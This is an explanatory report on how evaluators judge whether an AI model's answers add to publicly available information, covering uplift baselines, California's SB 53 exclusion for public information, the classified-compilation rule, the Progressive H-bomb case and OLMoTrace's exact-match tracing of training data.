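# Measuring whether an AI model's answers add anything to what public text already contains

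## What it means for an answer to add something to public text

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether an AI model could help someone cause severe harm, such as a biological attack or a large cyberattack. AI companies usually run these tests on large language models, the programs behind chatbots, before releasing them. Government institutes and academic researchers run the tests too. In many of them, evaluators ask the model for dangerous information and judge its answers. But language models learn from existing text, much of it public, so an accurate and alarming answer may contain nothing that a person couldn't have found in a library in an afternoon. To learn what a model changes, evaluators have to compare it with a baseline.

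The baseline is the set of resources a person is assumed to have without the model, typically a web search engine. Uplift is how much more a person can do with the model than without it. Marginal risk is the risk that the model adds beyond the baseline. The two terms are closely related, and the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), a survey of the evidence by a large group of experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, says that studies of marginal risk are commonly called "uplift studies". But uplift concerns a person attempting a task, while marginal risk concerns a society, which may already have defences that reduce the effect of the extra ability.

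### Why a baseline matters

In 2023 Soice and colleagues had three small groups of students with no scientific training use chatbots to explore how much the programs would help in planning a biological attack. The researchers concluded that language models would make dangerous agents widely accessible, even to people with little laboratory training. Peppin, Reuel and colleagues (2024) point out in *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* that the study did not compare the chatbots with what the internet offers. The students may have learned a great deal, but we can't tell from the study how much of it they could have learned using a search engine. Later trials added an internet-only group.

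The omission is common. Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, looked at red-teaming, in which testers try to draw harmful output from a model, and found that the reports rarely include a baseline of what motivated people could do with ordinary tools. The exercise usually stops once the harmful text appears. They recommend an experiment with three conditions instead: people with ordinary tools (web search included), the model by itself, and people with the model. The model works alone in one condition so that researchers can spot cases where a person merely passes on what the model wrote. Uplift is then a ratio:

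U = HAI / H

Here HAI is the performance of people with the model and H the performance of people without it. If people complete 10% of a task with a search engine and 30% with the model as well, U is 3. Because U divides by H, giving the baseline group too few resources inflates the result. If H falls to 5% without the search engine and the model still brings people to 30%, U is 6. When H is zero the ratio has no finite value, and Vaccaro and colleagues treat that case as a sign of a new capability that deserves the highest level of scrutiny.

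This ratio does not measure whether the text is new. A model could triple what people achieve even if every fact it gives them is already on the web.

### The six steps of Kapoor and colleagues

Much of the current thinking about marginal risk comes from a dispute over open-weight models. Anyone can download such a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it turns an input into an output, and the developer cannot take them back afterwards. Some researchers warned that these models could give accurate information about dangerous pathogens, and others replied that the information was already on the internet. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, thought the two sides were talking past each other because neither had spelled out how the models compared with what was already available. They set out six steps for making that comparison,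 drawing on threat modelling in computer security. One of their examples, using AI to find software flaws automatically, shows what each step involves.

1. **Threat identification.** The analyst names the misuse, how it would happen, and who would do it with what resources. For software flaws the actors range from lone hackers to states.
2. **Existing risk, without open models.** Attackers had automated tools for finding flaws long before language models.
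3. **Existing defences, without open models.** Defenders run the same kind of tools on their own software, and some companies pay outsiders who report flaws.
4. **Evidence of marginal risk.** Only here does the model come in. In early 2024 Kapoor and colleagues knew of no evidence that malicious users had succeeded in automating the search with open models.
5. **Ease of defending against the new risk.** Defences adapt, and language models can help the defenders as well.
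6. **Uncertainty and assumptions.** The analysis assumed that defenders would keep better access to the best tools and would invest in using them.

They judged the marginal risk in this case to be low at the time. By February 2026, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) described AI systems as particularly good at discovering vulnerabilities, and reported that one had found 77% of the flaws that competition organisers had planted in real software. An analyst who repeated the steps with this evidence would give different answers to the later ones.

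Kapoor and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion when they applied the same steps to sexual images of real people, altered without their consent. They found that open image models posed considerable marginal risk. Photoshop had made such images possible for decades, so what changed was mostly the effort required. Open models made the images far easier for people with no skill to produce, and users could adapt a model to a specific person.

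The step on evidence of marginal risk matters most for a model's answers. Kapoor and colleagues count biological information from an open model as a duplicate of an existing risk if it is also on Wikipedia. They also allow baselines other than the world as it stands. For example, one can compare an open release with a closed one, provided one honestly assesses how well the closed model's safeguards work.

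Kapoor and colleagues applied the steps to seven published misuse studies and found six incomplete. The biosecurity study among them had no account of existing risk and no evidence of marginal risk. They judged the six studies insufficient by themselves to show that open models had added to the danger, but did not call them wrong. They also acknowledged that their scheme does not weigh risks against the benefits of release or account for risks that nobody has thought of yet.

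### How often evaluators make the comparison

More than two years later, Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) made much the same complaint in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, published in November by the Chinese AI developer Z.AI and the safety organisation Concordia AI. They recommended that developers compare every open-weight release with existing tools and with proprietary models, and added that most current evaluations "still fail to measure models systematically against these baselines".

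This is weaker evidence about late 2026 than it looks. Tse and colleagues cite the January 2025 edition of the *International AI Safety Report*, which says that most current research does not evaluate the marginal risk of open models. That finding is nearly two years old and covers only research on open models. A January 2026 review by Vaccaro and colleagues also points that way, since it found small samples and missing control conditions in uplift studies by Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. Most studies probably still omit the comparison, but none of these sources provides an up-to-date count.

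Evaluators who use a baseline have to decide whether to update it as new models come out. If they compare each new model with everything already available, including last year's models, every release can look harmless while the total risk grows. If ten releases each raise the risk by 10%, it ends up about 2.6 times as high as at the start. The 2025 report calls this the "boiling frog" problem and argues that companies or regulators need to set a level of tolerable risk first. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* repeats the warning about small increases and adds that marginal risk is complex to estimate in practice.

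OpenAI took a different approach in the April 2025 version of its safety rules. According to the blog post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, the company's threshold for biological and chemical risk is meaningful assistance "relative to unlimited access to baseline of tools available in 2021". That is the year before ChatGPT, so ChatGPT and later chatbots can never become part of the baseline. Over time, however, the comparison reveals less about what any one release changes. The threshold may also be replaced, since eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported in August that OpenAI was preparing another version of the rules. Another developer's threshold, which *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) examines, requires "material uplift (beyond other publicly available research or tools)". That wording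 seems to allow the baseline to include other public models, and the developer does not define "material".

### Words, information and people

"It's already public" can mean that the words are public, that the information is public, or that a person could have found the information and used it. People often switch between these meanings. An invented example, with letters in place of real materials, helps distinguish them.

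A paintings conservator asks a language model whether solvent S will lift varnish V without harming pigment P. Web page A contains the sentence "S dissolves V", and page B contains the sentence "S leaves P unharmed", but no page mentions V and P together. The model replies, "Yes, S will lift V without harming P." The two sentences are scattered facts, meaning that each is public but they appear in different documents, and neither document states what follows from combining them.

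The reply's wording is new. A computer would usually check this by comparing tokens, the words or pieces of words that language models process ("unharmed" might be one token, or might split into "un" and "harmed"). A run of n consecutive words or tokens is called an n-gram. Counted in whole words and without the "Yes", the reply contains five 3-grams, from "S will lift" to "without harming P". None of them occurs on page A or page B, and no other page can contain a run of words that includes both V and P, since no page mentions both. But new wording is poor evidence of new information. A paraphrase of page A, such as "V comes off with S", would pass the same check, yet the conservator could learn nothing from it that isn't on page A.

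Whether the information is public is harder to settle. Both facts are public, but the conclusion drawn from them isn't written anywhere, although a reader with the two pages side by side would draw it in seconds. Lawmakers and others who write rules about public information, such as California's exclusion for it, have to decide whether such a conclusion counts as public. The inference is also less certain than it looks. Page A might describe a long soak and page B a quick wipe, in which case whoever draws the conclusion has added an assumption that neither page contains.

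Whether a person could have found and used the answer without a model depends on the person. A search for V and P together turns up no page about both. A search for solvents that remove V leads to page A, and another on S and P leads to page B, but only someone who thinks to split the question will find both pages. *Web search in Latin America* (2026), a study of news sources, explains that search engines match short keyword queries against an index and return a ranked list, while language models can turn one long question into several searches and return a single written reply. It also notes that people who use language models are less likely to see which sources went into the reply. An experienced conservator might save an hour by asking a model. A beginner might get an answer they would not otherwise have found, but could still lack the manual skill to apply it without ruining the painting.

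In January 2024 the US National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology, in a passage that Peppin and colleagues quote, concluded that language models did not significantly increase the risk of someone creating a bioweapon, because they provided no information beyond what was on the internet. The conclusion may well have been right about the models of that time, but it does not follow from the lack of new information. A model that offers no new facts can still find, select and combine existing ones for someone who could not have done so alone, just as image models raised the risk of altered pictures without revealing any secret information.

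New information can also matter less than expected. Peppin and colleagues stress that an attacker needs materials, equipment and practical skill as well as knowledge. In 2024, they knew of no empirical study that linked getting information from a language model to the later stages of an attack.

### Which text counts as public

The reference corpus is the text someone checks an answer against, and "public text" can refer to at least three such corpora.

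Public text can mean the model's training data. *A View of How Language Models Will Transform Law* (2024) lists the training data of GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020, as a large crawl of the web, a second collection of web text, two collections of books and the English Wikipedia, about 500 billion tokens in all. Even a large crawl misses part of the web, because the software that collects pages has limited resources. Outsiders cannot confidently list the training data of most newer models, since developers who publish a model's weights usually keep its training data private. A model that can use a search engine can also answer from a page that was never in its training data.

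"Public text" can also mean the searchable web, which is what most evaluators have in mind when they give a control group internet access. It changes from day to day, and some of it is behind paywalls. Search rankings also strongly affect what people click on, so people may never see a public page that is far down the list.

The widest corpus is everything published anywhere, including printed books, old journals and theses held by only one library. A checker can prove that a statement was published by finding it, but nobody has a searchable copy of the whole corpus, so failing to find the statement is very weak evidence that it was never published.

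Whether the conservator's answer counts as new can depend on the choice of corpus. Suppose page B is in a 1974 museum bulletin that nobody has scanned, instead of on the web. It is then missing from the training data and from every search result, so a model that still answers yes has either guessed or reasoned from other chemistry. Someone who checks the answer against the web will call the fact about P new, but someone who checks the museum's library will find it in the bulletin.

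## California's exclusion for public information and the older rule on compilations

California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, was the first US state law on the most powerful AI models. It requires large developers to publish how they assess and manage "catastrophic risk", which the law defines to exclude risks from information that people can already get elsewhere. US secrecy rules take nearly the opposite approach, allowing officials to classify a collection of facts even when every fact in it is unclassified.

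### What SB 53 leaves out

The law's text is in *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an entry in AGORA, a database of AI laws. The law defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level assistance with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or a crime such as murder or theft without meaningful human supervision, or escaping the control of its developer or user.

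The legislators then excluded any risk from information a model outputs if that information is "publicly accessible in a substantially similar form from a source other than a foundation ...". A foundation model is trained on broad data, built for general output and adaptable to many tasks, which describes practically every large language model.

California requires developers with annual revenue above $500 million that train models with more than 10^26 computing operations to publish a framework describing their thresholds for catastrophic risk and their safeguards. They must also summarise their risk assessments when they release a model, and report critical safety incidents to a state office, including harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about. If the exclusion covers a risk, a developer can leave it out of the framework and the assessments, and may not have to report the resulting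 harm as that type of incident.

### The exclusion phrase by phrase

The exclusion covers *information*, while the definition's clause on weapons covers *assistance*. The difference is clear when a model carries out a cyberattack by itself. It doesn't matter that the technique is in a textbook, because the risk comes from what the model does. The difference is less clear when someone describes a failed attempt at a task and asks a chatbot what went wrong. The reply may contain only public facts, but picking the one that matters is a service no web page provides. A developer could argue that everything a chatbot writes is information. A regulator could reply that "expert-level assistance" must mean more than supplying facts, or the legislators would have written something narrower.

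The phrase "publicly accessible" doesn't specify who must be able to get the information or how much effort it may take. A bulletin that survives in only one museum library is accessible to anyone willing to travel there, as is a paywalled article to anyone willing to pay. Leaked documents are harder to classify because the public can read them even though nobody was supposed to release them. The phrase also doesn't specify when the information must be accessible, so it's unclear how to treat information that becomes public only after a developer has assessed the model.

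Whether the exclusion covers scattered facts depends mainly on the words "in a substantially similar form". If "form" includes how the information is organised, an ordered set of instructions is not in a similar form to the same facts spread across forty papers, and the exclusion doesn't apply. If the phrase only means that small differences in wording don't matter, a developer could check an answer one sentence at a time, find each sentence's content on some website and exclude the whole answer. The words "a source" favour the first reading, because they suggest that a single source has to contain the information. Patent examiners work under a similar limit when they test whether an invention is new, since they can't combine documents. But the singular wording is weak evidence, because California's codes generally treat the singular as including the plural.

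The last phrase, "other than a foundation model", is the clearest. Information does not count as public just because another company's chatbot, or last year's, can provide it. This deals with part of the "boiling frog" problem, in which each release looks harmless compared with the one before. But the phrase doesn't settle what happens when someone posts a chatbot's reply on a blog. The source could be the blog, which isn't a foundation model, or the chatbot, which is. Developers will run into this case more often as models write more of the web.

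The statute defines twelve terms, including "affiliate" and "property", but not "publicly accessible" or "substantially similar". From January 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend updates every year, but only to the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer", which determine who has to comply. Developers will probably be the first to interpret the exclusion, as they write their own frameworks.

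### From the "ordinary person" to "substantially similar form"

An early version of SB 1047, a previous Californian bill, instead covered harms that would be "significantly more difficult to cause without access to a covered model", according to an analysis by the California Senate Judiciary Committee. This is close to a test of uplift, because it compares what someone could do with and without the model.

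The test had changed by the time the bill passed in August 2024. The final text, California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), excluded harms from information that was "otherwise reasonably publicly accessible by an ordinary person" from other sources. The blog post *my takes on sb 1047* took this to exclude harms from any public information. A reader replied that a developer could still be liable for supplying public information if an ordinary person couldn't reasonably have accessed it. The reader seems to have been right, since a thesis that only a specialist would know how to find is public but not reasonably accessible to an ordinary person.

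SB 53 drops SB 1047's reference to an ordinary person, which makes the exclusion broader because an obscure publication may now be enough. It also makes the exclusion narrower by requiring the public information to be in a similar form. SB 1047 had no such requirement and referred to "sources" in the plural, so a developer could have argued that an ordinary person could collect the facts from several places.

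The two bills also differ on which AI models can count as public sources. SB 1047 ruled out only "covered models" and their derivatives, and until 2027 a newly trained model was covered only if its training took more than 10^26 operations and cost over $100 million. If a small free chatbot gave the same answer as a large model, the large model's developer could have cited the chatbot as a public source. The developer can't do this under SB 53, which rules out all foundation models, including small ones.

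Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024, mainly because it regulated models by size and cost and took no account of how people used them. He then set up a working group, which recommended in June 2025 that policymakers focus on marginal risk, and gave search engines as an example of the older technology to compare against. California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), an analysis for a hearing on September 11, quotes that advice. According to the analysis, amendments made after the committee first approved the new bill, SB 53, narrowed it "to address opposition concerns". They added the exclusion for public information, removed mandatory audits, and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million.

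The same analysis contains the best evidence that legislators did not want to exclude scattered public facts. The committee's staff contrast a search engine, which might direct someone to dangerous information, with a frontier model, which can synthesise the information and guide the user. If synthesis makes the model dangerous, it would be odd to ignore an answer because the facts in it were public. But the passage explains why the bill covers weapons and cyberattacks, and doesn't mention the exclusion. A court might consult it to resolve an ambiguity but wouldn't have to follow it. The staff also offer little evidence that a model adds biological risk beyond what a search engine does, because they rely on the student exercise by Soice and colleagues, which had no internet-only comparison.

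New York copied California's exclusion word for word in New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, which amends the state's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act. The legislature passed the act in 2025, but Governor Kathy Hochul proposed a complete rewrite. According to Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025), legislative leaders won some changes before she signed the act in December, on the understanding that much of it would be rewritten in 2026 to match California's language. Gluck's *Comparison of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act* calls the two definitions of catastrophic risk identical, but points out that New York gave its regulator the power to make rules, while California relies on recommendations to its legislature. New York's regulator may therefore be the first to say what "substantially similar" means.

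In July 2026, Illinois enacted the first state law to require independent safety audits of frontier models, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) reports that the law, like California's, excludes information that is already public. Auditors may have to decide whether a developer was right to treat a risk as excluded, with no more guidance than the developer had.

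### Baselines in company rules

SB 53 lets developers set their own thresholds and requires them to comply with the frameworks they publish. A company's choice of baseline can therefore have legal force, even if it is stricter than the state's.

OpenAI's 2025 *Preparedness Framework* compares a model with the tools available in 2021. Its threshold concerns helping "novices", meaning anyone with a basic relevant technical background, create known biological or chemical threats. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* criticises the framework for leaving unclear whether the model has to enable 0.01% of novices or all of them. SB 53 avoids this problem only because its exclusion doesn't mention people.

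The two baselines can give different results for the same answer. If a chatbot in 2026 repeats a technique first described on a website in 2024, SB 53 excludes the risk because the website is public. Under OpenAI's 2021 baseline, the answer probably still counts as assistance, although "tools available in 2021" might also mean a 2021 search engine used on today's web. OpenAI's baseline can also be the broader one, because it arguably includes GPT-3, a foundation model that OpenAI was already selling access to in 2021. California's baseline can never include a foundation model.

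The 2025 framework seems to have remained in use after at least the first reports that OpenAI was replacing it. On September 1, 2026, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that Astra was the company's first model to meet the framework's "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity, and linked to the 2025 update. But OpenAI has a separate document for complying with state laws, the *Frontier Governance Framework*. OpenAI identifies it there as the company's framework under California's SB 53, so a regulator enforcing that law would probably start with it.

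Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, used a baseline without a date in its first safety policy, from September 2023. One safety level covered models that substantially increased the risk of catastrophic misuse compared with "non-AI baselines" such as search engines or textbooks. This baseline is close to California's later idea of a source other than a foundation model. Anthropic's more recent thresholds for chemical and biological weapons are CB-1, which concerns significant help to people with basic technical training who want to make known weapons, and CB-2, which concerns significant help to expert teams with novel weapons. Calling help significant implies a comparison, which Anthropic has made partly through trials whose control group has the internet but no model.

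A check against public text would be of little use for CB-2. Nobody has published instructions for a weapon that doesn't exist yet, so a search would find no match whether the model had made a real advance or written nonsense.

### When unclassified facts add up to a secret

Executive Order 13526, which President Barack Obama signed in December 2009, governs how US officials classify national security information. Under section 1.7(e), officials may classify a compilation of individually unclassified items only if it reveals an "additional association or relationship" that meets the order's ordinary standards for classification and that the individual items do not already reveal. Those standards include a finding that disclosure could reasonably be expected to damage national security, and the official must be able to identify or describe the damage.

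Suppose a military base has three unclassified documents: a canteen order, a bus timetable and a list of cancelled leave. None of them gives a unit's departure date, but someone who reads all three can work it out. An official could classify a file that combines them. If the bus timetable gave the departure date, the official couldn't use this rule, because the timetable alone would reveal the secret.

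The order applies only to information that the government owns, produces or controls, so it doesn't normally cover a person taking notes in a public library or a private company's chatbot. The rule is easy to overuse, because almost any harmless fact might reveal something sensitive when combined with others, and outsiders can't check that claim without knowing which other facts an adversary has. In *The Mosaic Theory, National Security, and the Freedom of Information Act*, David Pozen (2005) accepted the basic idea but found that agencies refusing requests for documents had applied it in ways that nobody could disprove. He argued that judges should examine agencies' use of it more closely.

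A developer who counted every dangerous combination of public facts against a model would face the same objection. Evaluators would need a way to show that a particular combination matters, or the rule would cover nearly everything the model writes.

### United States v. Progressive

The best-known attempt to restrict a private author's compilation came thirty years before Obama's order, under the Atomic Energy Act of 1954. The act treats most information about nuclear weapons design as restricted from the moment anyone produces it until the government declassifies it. Lawyers often call such information "born secret". The act could therefore apply to someone who had never worked for the government.

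In early 1979 *The Progressive*, a political magazine, was preparing to publish an article by Howard Morland, a freelance journalist, about the hydrogen bomb. Morland wanted to show that secrecy about nuclear weapons kept the public out of debates about them. He had no access to classified documents, and said he had put the article together from published material, visits to facilities and interviews. The Department of Energy saw a draft and objected to parts of it. The editors refused to remove them, and the government went to court in March.

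The government argued that some of the article's contents were not public, and that even information from public sources could be restricted if compiling it created a grave danger to the country. The magazine replied that the material was already public and that the First Amendment protected its right to publish. Scientists gave evidence for both sides, some of it in secret, so Morland and the editors couldn't read parts of their own case file.

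Judge Robert Warren issued a preliminary injunction on March 26, 1979, barring the magazine from publishing the disputed material while the case continued. He wrote that the article contained concepts he did not find in the public realm. He doubted that it was a do-it-yourself guide, but thought it might help a medium-sized country develop a weapon faster by helping it avoid dead ends. In today's terms, he was saying that the article might provide uplift, measured by time saved.

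Warren and Morland could both have been right about the sources. If Morland collected public facts and worked out for himself how they fitted together, his conclusion wasn't public even though every fact behind it was. Warren could rely on his finding that something in the article was new, so the injunction doesn't clearly show that he accepted the government's argument about compilations.

The magazine appealed. On September 16, 1979, before the appeals court had ruled, another Madison publication, the *Press Connection*, printed a letter by Charles Hansen, a computer programmer who had researched the subject himself. The letter contained much of the same information as Morland's article. The government abandoned its case the next day, and *The Progressive* published the article in its November issue. The case is a weak precedent because it rests on one trial judge's provisional order, which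 no higher court reviewed.

### The conservator's answer under each rule

Suppose the previous section's answer, that solvent S lifts varnish V without harming pigment P, were dangerous enough for these rules to matter, and that the government controlled the file containing it. How the rules treat the answer would then depend on where it already exists. In the table, "excluded" means that a developer could disregard the risk.

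| What is already public | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 | Compilation rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| One web page contains the whole answer | Excluded | Excluded | Does not apply |
| One unscanned museum bulletin contains the whole answer | Probably not excluded | Excluded if a single library copy counts as accessible | Does not apply |
| Page A covers the varnish and page B covers the pigment | Excluded if an ordinary person could reasonably get the answer from both | Depends on the meaning of "form" | Officials may classify the combination |

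If "form" in SB 53 includes how information is organised, two separate pages are not enough for the exclusion to apply, and California's rule, much like the compilation rule, treats the combined answer as more than its parts. The two rules conflict only if a developer may match the answer to the web piece by piece. Even then, a piece may be missing, because the two pages may describe different treatments. A developer who checked each half separately would find a source for both and could easily overlook the missing piece.

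If an official classified the combination, pages A and B would both stay on the web. The secret would last only until somebody else put them together and published the result, much as Hansen published his letter in 1979.

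## OLMoTrace: looking up an answer's exact words in the training data

In 2025, researchers at the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit laboratory in Seattle, released a tool called OLMoTrace. It highlights the parts of a chatbot's answer that occur word for word in the model's training data, and shows the documents that contain them. It searches trillions of words in a few seconds. The tool works with the institute's own OLMo models, whose training data is public.

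OLMoTrace relies on exact lookup, which checks whether a string of words or tokens occurs in a reference corpus. If the search finds a string, the string is definitely in the corpus, but it's much harder to tell from that whether the answer adds anything.

### How a suffix array finds a phrase

A suffix array lets a computer find a phrase without reading the whole corpus, which would take far too long with trillions of tokens. It is built in advance and lists every position in the corpus, sorted alphabetically by the text that starts there, so the computer can search it the way people search a dictionary.

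Take a corpus that consists of the two web pages from the conservator example, "S dissolves V" and "S leaves P unharmed". If each word counts as a token and the mark # separates the pages, the corpus has eight tokens:

S dissolves V # S leaves P unharmed

A suffix is everything from a given token to the end of the corpus, so this corpus has eight suffixes. In alphabetical order, with # after all the letters, they are:

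| Row | Starts at token | Suffix |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | dissolves V # S leaves P unharmed |
| 2 | 6 | leaves P unharmed |
| 3 | 7 | P unharmed |
| 4 | 1 | S dissolves V # S leaves P unharmed |
| 5 | 5 | S leaves P unharmed |
| 6 | 8 | unharmed |
| 7 | 3 | V # S leaves P unharmed |
| 8 | 4 | # S leaves P unharmed |

The suffix array is the middle column: 2, 6, 7, 1, 5, 8, 3, 4. The computer doesn't need to store the suffixes themselves, because each number is the position in the corpus where one starts.

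To find "S leaves", the computer starts near the middle, at row 4, "S dissolves". "S leaves" comes later in the alphabet, so the computer can ignore rows 1 to 4. It then tries row 6, "unharmed", which comes too late. That leaves only row 5, which matches. Each comparison rules out about half of the remaining rows, so doubling the size of the corpus adds only one comparison. A corpus of a few trillion tokens takes about 40 comparisons.

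Counting is just as quick, because suffixes that begin with the same words are next to each other. "S" begins only rows 4 and 5, so it occurs twice.

A search for a phrase that isn't in the corpus can still find the longest opening part that is. The model's reply to the conservator contains "S will lift V", which isn't in the corpus. In alphabetical order it would fall between rows 5 and 6, so if any opening part of it occurs in the corpus, the longest one must be at the start of one of those rows. Row 5 begins with "S" and row 6 doesn't, so the longest match is "S". OLMoTrace uses this method to find the longest match starting at any given point in an answer with a single search.

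### infini-gram and infini-gram mini

In *Infini-gram*, Liu, Min and colleagues (2024) built suffix arrays for four public collections of training text totaling 5 trillion tokens. The index takes seven bytes per token, two for the token itself and five for its entry in the suffix array. For a collection of 1.4 trillion tokens, it took about 10 terabytes (TB), and one large computer built it in about two days. Counting a phrase took less than 20 milliseconds on average, whether the phrase had two tokens or a thousand. The older method, which stores a count for every n-gram, would need 28 TB for the same collection just to cover five-token phrases.

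Storage becomes a problem when the index covers larger parts of the web. In *INFINI-GRAM MINI*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025) used a compressed relative of the suffix array called an FM-index. It rearranges the text to make it compress well, stores only some of the suffix array's entries, and works out the rest during a search. The index is 0.44 times the size of the text, while the original infini-gram's is several times larger than the text. Indexing 46 TB of text, including three monthly crawls of the web, took the equivalent of 50 days on one computer. Searches are slower than with the original infini-gram, however. Counting the occurrences of a string of up to ten characters took at most 0.4 seconds, but a string of 1,000 characters took up to 25 seconds.

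They used the index to check whether the questions in popular AI tests had leaked onto the web. They cut each test item into overlapping pieces of 50 characters and calculated the share that occurred in a web crawl. By this measure, up to 40% of SQuAD, a reading test, was contaminated. Exact lookup works well for this because leaked test items, unlike most chatbot answers, are usually copies, and long items have distinctive wording.

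### The five steps of OLMoTrace

Liu, Blanton and colleagues (2025) built OLMoTrace on infini-gram. For the largest OLMo model they covered, the index contains the full training data, 4.6 trillion tokens in 3.2 billion documents. OLMoTrace processes an answer in five steps.

1. It finds every maximal matching span, meaning a run of tokens that occurs in the training data and isn't part of a longer run that also does. A span can't continue past the end of a sentence or line, or start or finish in the middle of a word.
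2. It keeps only the most distinctive spans. To score a span, it multiplies together how frequent each token is in the training data, which gives the span's unigram probability. Three words that each make up 1% of the text score one in a million, while two words that each make up 0.001% score one in ten billion, so the two rare words win. The number of spans it keeps is 5% of the number of tokens in the answer, rounded up.
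3. It retrieves up to ten passages from the training data for each remaining span. If a span occurs more often than that, it picks ten at random.
4. It merges spans that overlap, so that the reader sees a single highlight, and merges passages from the same document.
5. It ranks the documents with BM25, a standard formula from search engines that rewards documents for sharing rare words with a query. Here the query is the user's question together with the model's answer. Brighter colours mark the more relevant documents and spans.

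In a test on 98 conversations, where answers averaged 458 tokens, the first three steps took 4.46 seconds per answer. The filter would keep 23 spans from an answer of that length.

Liu and colleagues also tested how relevant the documents were. A human expert scored the five highest-ranked documents for each conversation from 0 (a different topic) to 3 (a direct match in topic and scope). The top document scored 1.90 on average and the top five 1.43. Scores from OpenAI's GPT-4o for the same documents were slightly lower, at 1.73 and 1.28, but put them in mostly the same order as the expert's. The researchers then used GPT-4o's scores to adjust the tool, and the final version's documents scored 1.82 and 1.50.

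With the final settings, GPT-4o gave 63% of the top documents a score of 2 or 3, so more than a third were about another topic, too broad or too vague. These scores may be a little high, since the researchers tuned the tool to raise them. They also measure only whether a document is about the right subject, so one that contradicts the answer could still score 3.

The fourth step can mislead readers when the facts are scattered across documents. Suppose one document contains "solvent S lifts old" and another contains "lifts old varnish V". If an answer contains "solvent S lifts old varnish V", the two matches overlap, and OLMoTrace highlights the whole phrase even if no document contains it.

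*LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?* (Barmina, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech, 2026) corrects this with SimpleTrace, a version of the tool that merges two spans only if the combined text also occurs in the corpus. SimpleTrace can also let a match continue past the end of a sentence, which helps with computer code and lists, and it checks whether the entire answer occurs in one document. Barmina and colleagues found that only part of OLMoTrace's code was public, although Liu and colleagues describe it as fully open source, and had to rebuild the rest from the description in its paper. On 64 passages copied from the training data, the rebuilt OLMoTrace took 141 seconds and SimpleTrace took 7.4.

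### What a match proves

A match proves that the string is in the corpus. But Liu and colleagues warn users against assuming that a matching document caused the answer, and against treating it as evidence or a citation for what the answer says.

When OLMoTrace finds a phrase in a training document, the model may still have learned it from a different document, or put it together from ordinary grammar without copying it. Other methods try to estimate how much each training document influenced an answer, but Liu and colleagues consider them to require too much computation for trillions of tokens. A matching document may also contradict the answer, so a reader has to open it to check. For example, a page that says "it is a myth that S dissolves V" contains the words "S dissolves V", so it would match an answer that repeats the myth.

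Other researchers' descriptions of the tool can omit this caution. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of research on how AI models work internally, discusses a short biography of the singer Celine Dion that matches the training data in several places. The survey concludes that the process enables "identification and attribution of memorised content". But thousands of web pages probably contain a phrase such as "Born on March 30, 1968, in", and a match can't show which of them the model learned it from, if any.

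Short matches are also very common by chance. Liu and colleagues tested infini-gram in 2024 by checking documents written by people against 360 billion tokens of other text. At a typical point in a document, the previous six tokens also appeared in the same order somewhere in that text. Barmina and colleagues found similar results for sentences they knew did not appear in full in the training data. The longest match averaged between 6.5 and 8 tokens, and one reached 49. To rule out coincidences, they counted a match as long only if it had at least 50 tokens. The reply to the conservator has about ten, so even a complete match would fall well short of that threshold.

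### What a missing match proves

When exact lookup finds nothing, the wording is new to that corpus, but the information may not be. In *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets*, Gurioli, D'Ascenzo and colleagues (2026) tested whether OLMoTrace could find the original source of code after small changes. They cut fragments out of 100,000 pieces of code and renamed some of the variables and functions, as programmers do when they adapt code, without changing what the program did. Each word longer than three letters that appeared at least three times in a fragment had a 20% chance of being replaced with a random string.

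They measured success by mean reciprocal rank, which scores each fragment 1 if the original is the first result, a half if it is second, a third if it is third, and so on, then averages the scores. With fragments of 60 tokens, OLMoTrace scored 44.3% and their own tool 89.6%. Their tool first uses a neural network to find 100 similar pieces of code, then compares many short samples from each, so one changed name affects only a few samples. In OLMoTrace, each changed name cuts a long match into shorter ones, which many unrelated files also contain. OLMoTrace did better with fragments of seven tokens, which rarely include a changed name.

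The gap may be somewhat exaggerated, because Gurioli and colleagues seem to have applied the renaming procedure to all of OLMoTrace's fragments but only half of those in their own tool's test. They also describe the OLMoTrace experiment as preliminary and give no score for it on unaltered code, so it's hard to tell how much of the shortfall comes from renaming. OLMoTrace still often found the original despite the renaming, and its score rose to 67.3% with fragments of 480 tokens. A proper paraphrase, with a different word order and few words in common, would leave much less exact text to match.

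Models also rarely copy long passages when people aren't trying to make them. Barmina and colleagues gave three openly documented models everyday sentences to continue, and fewer than 1% of the continuations contained a match of 50 tokens or more. The share rose to between 9% and 14% when the prompt was the start of a training document. These were base models, without the extra training that turns a model into a chatbot, so the figures may differ for chatbots. If they are similar, an evaluator who checks ordinary answers for long matches will nearly always find none, whether or not the information is public.

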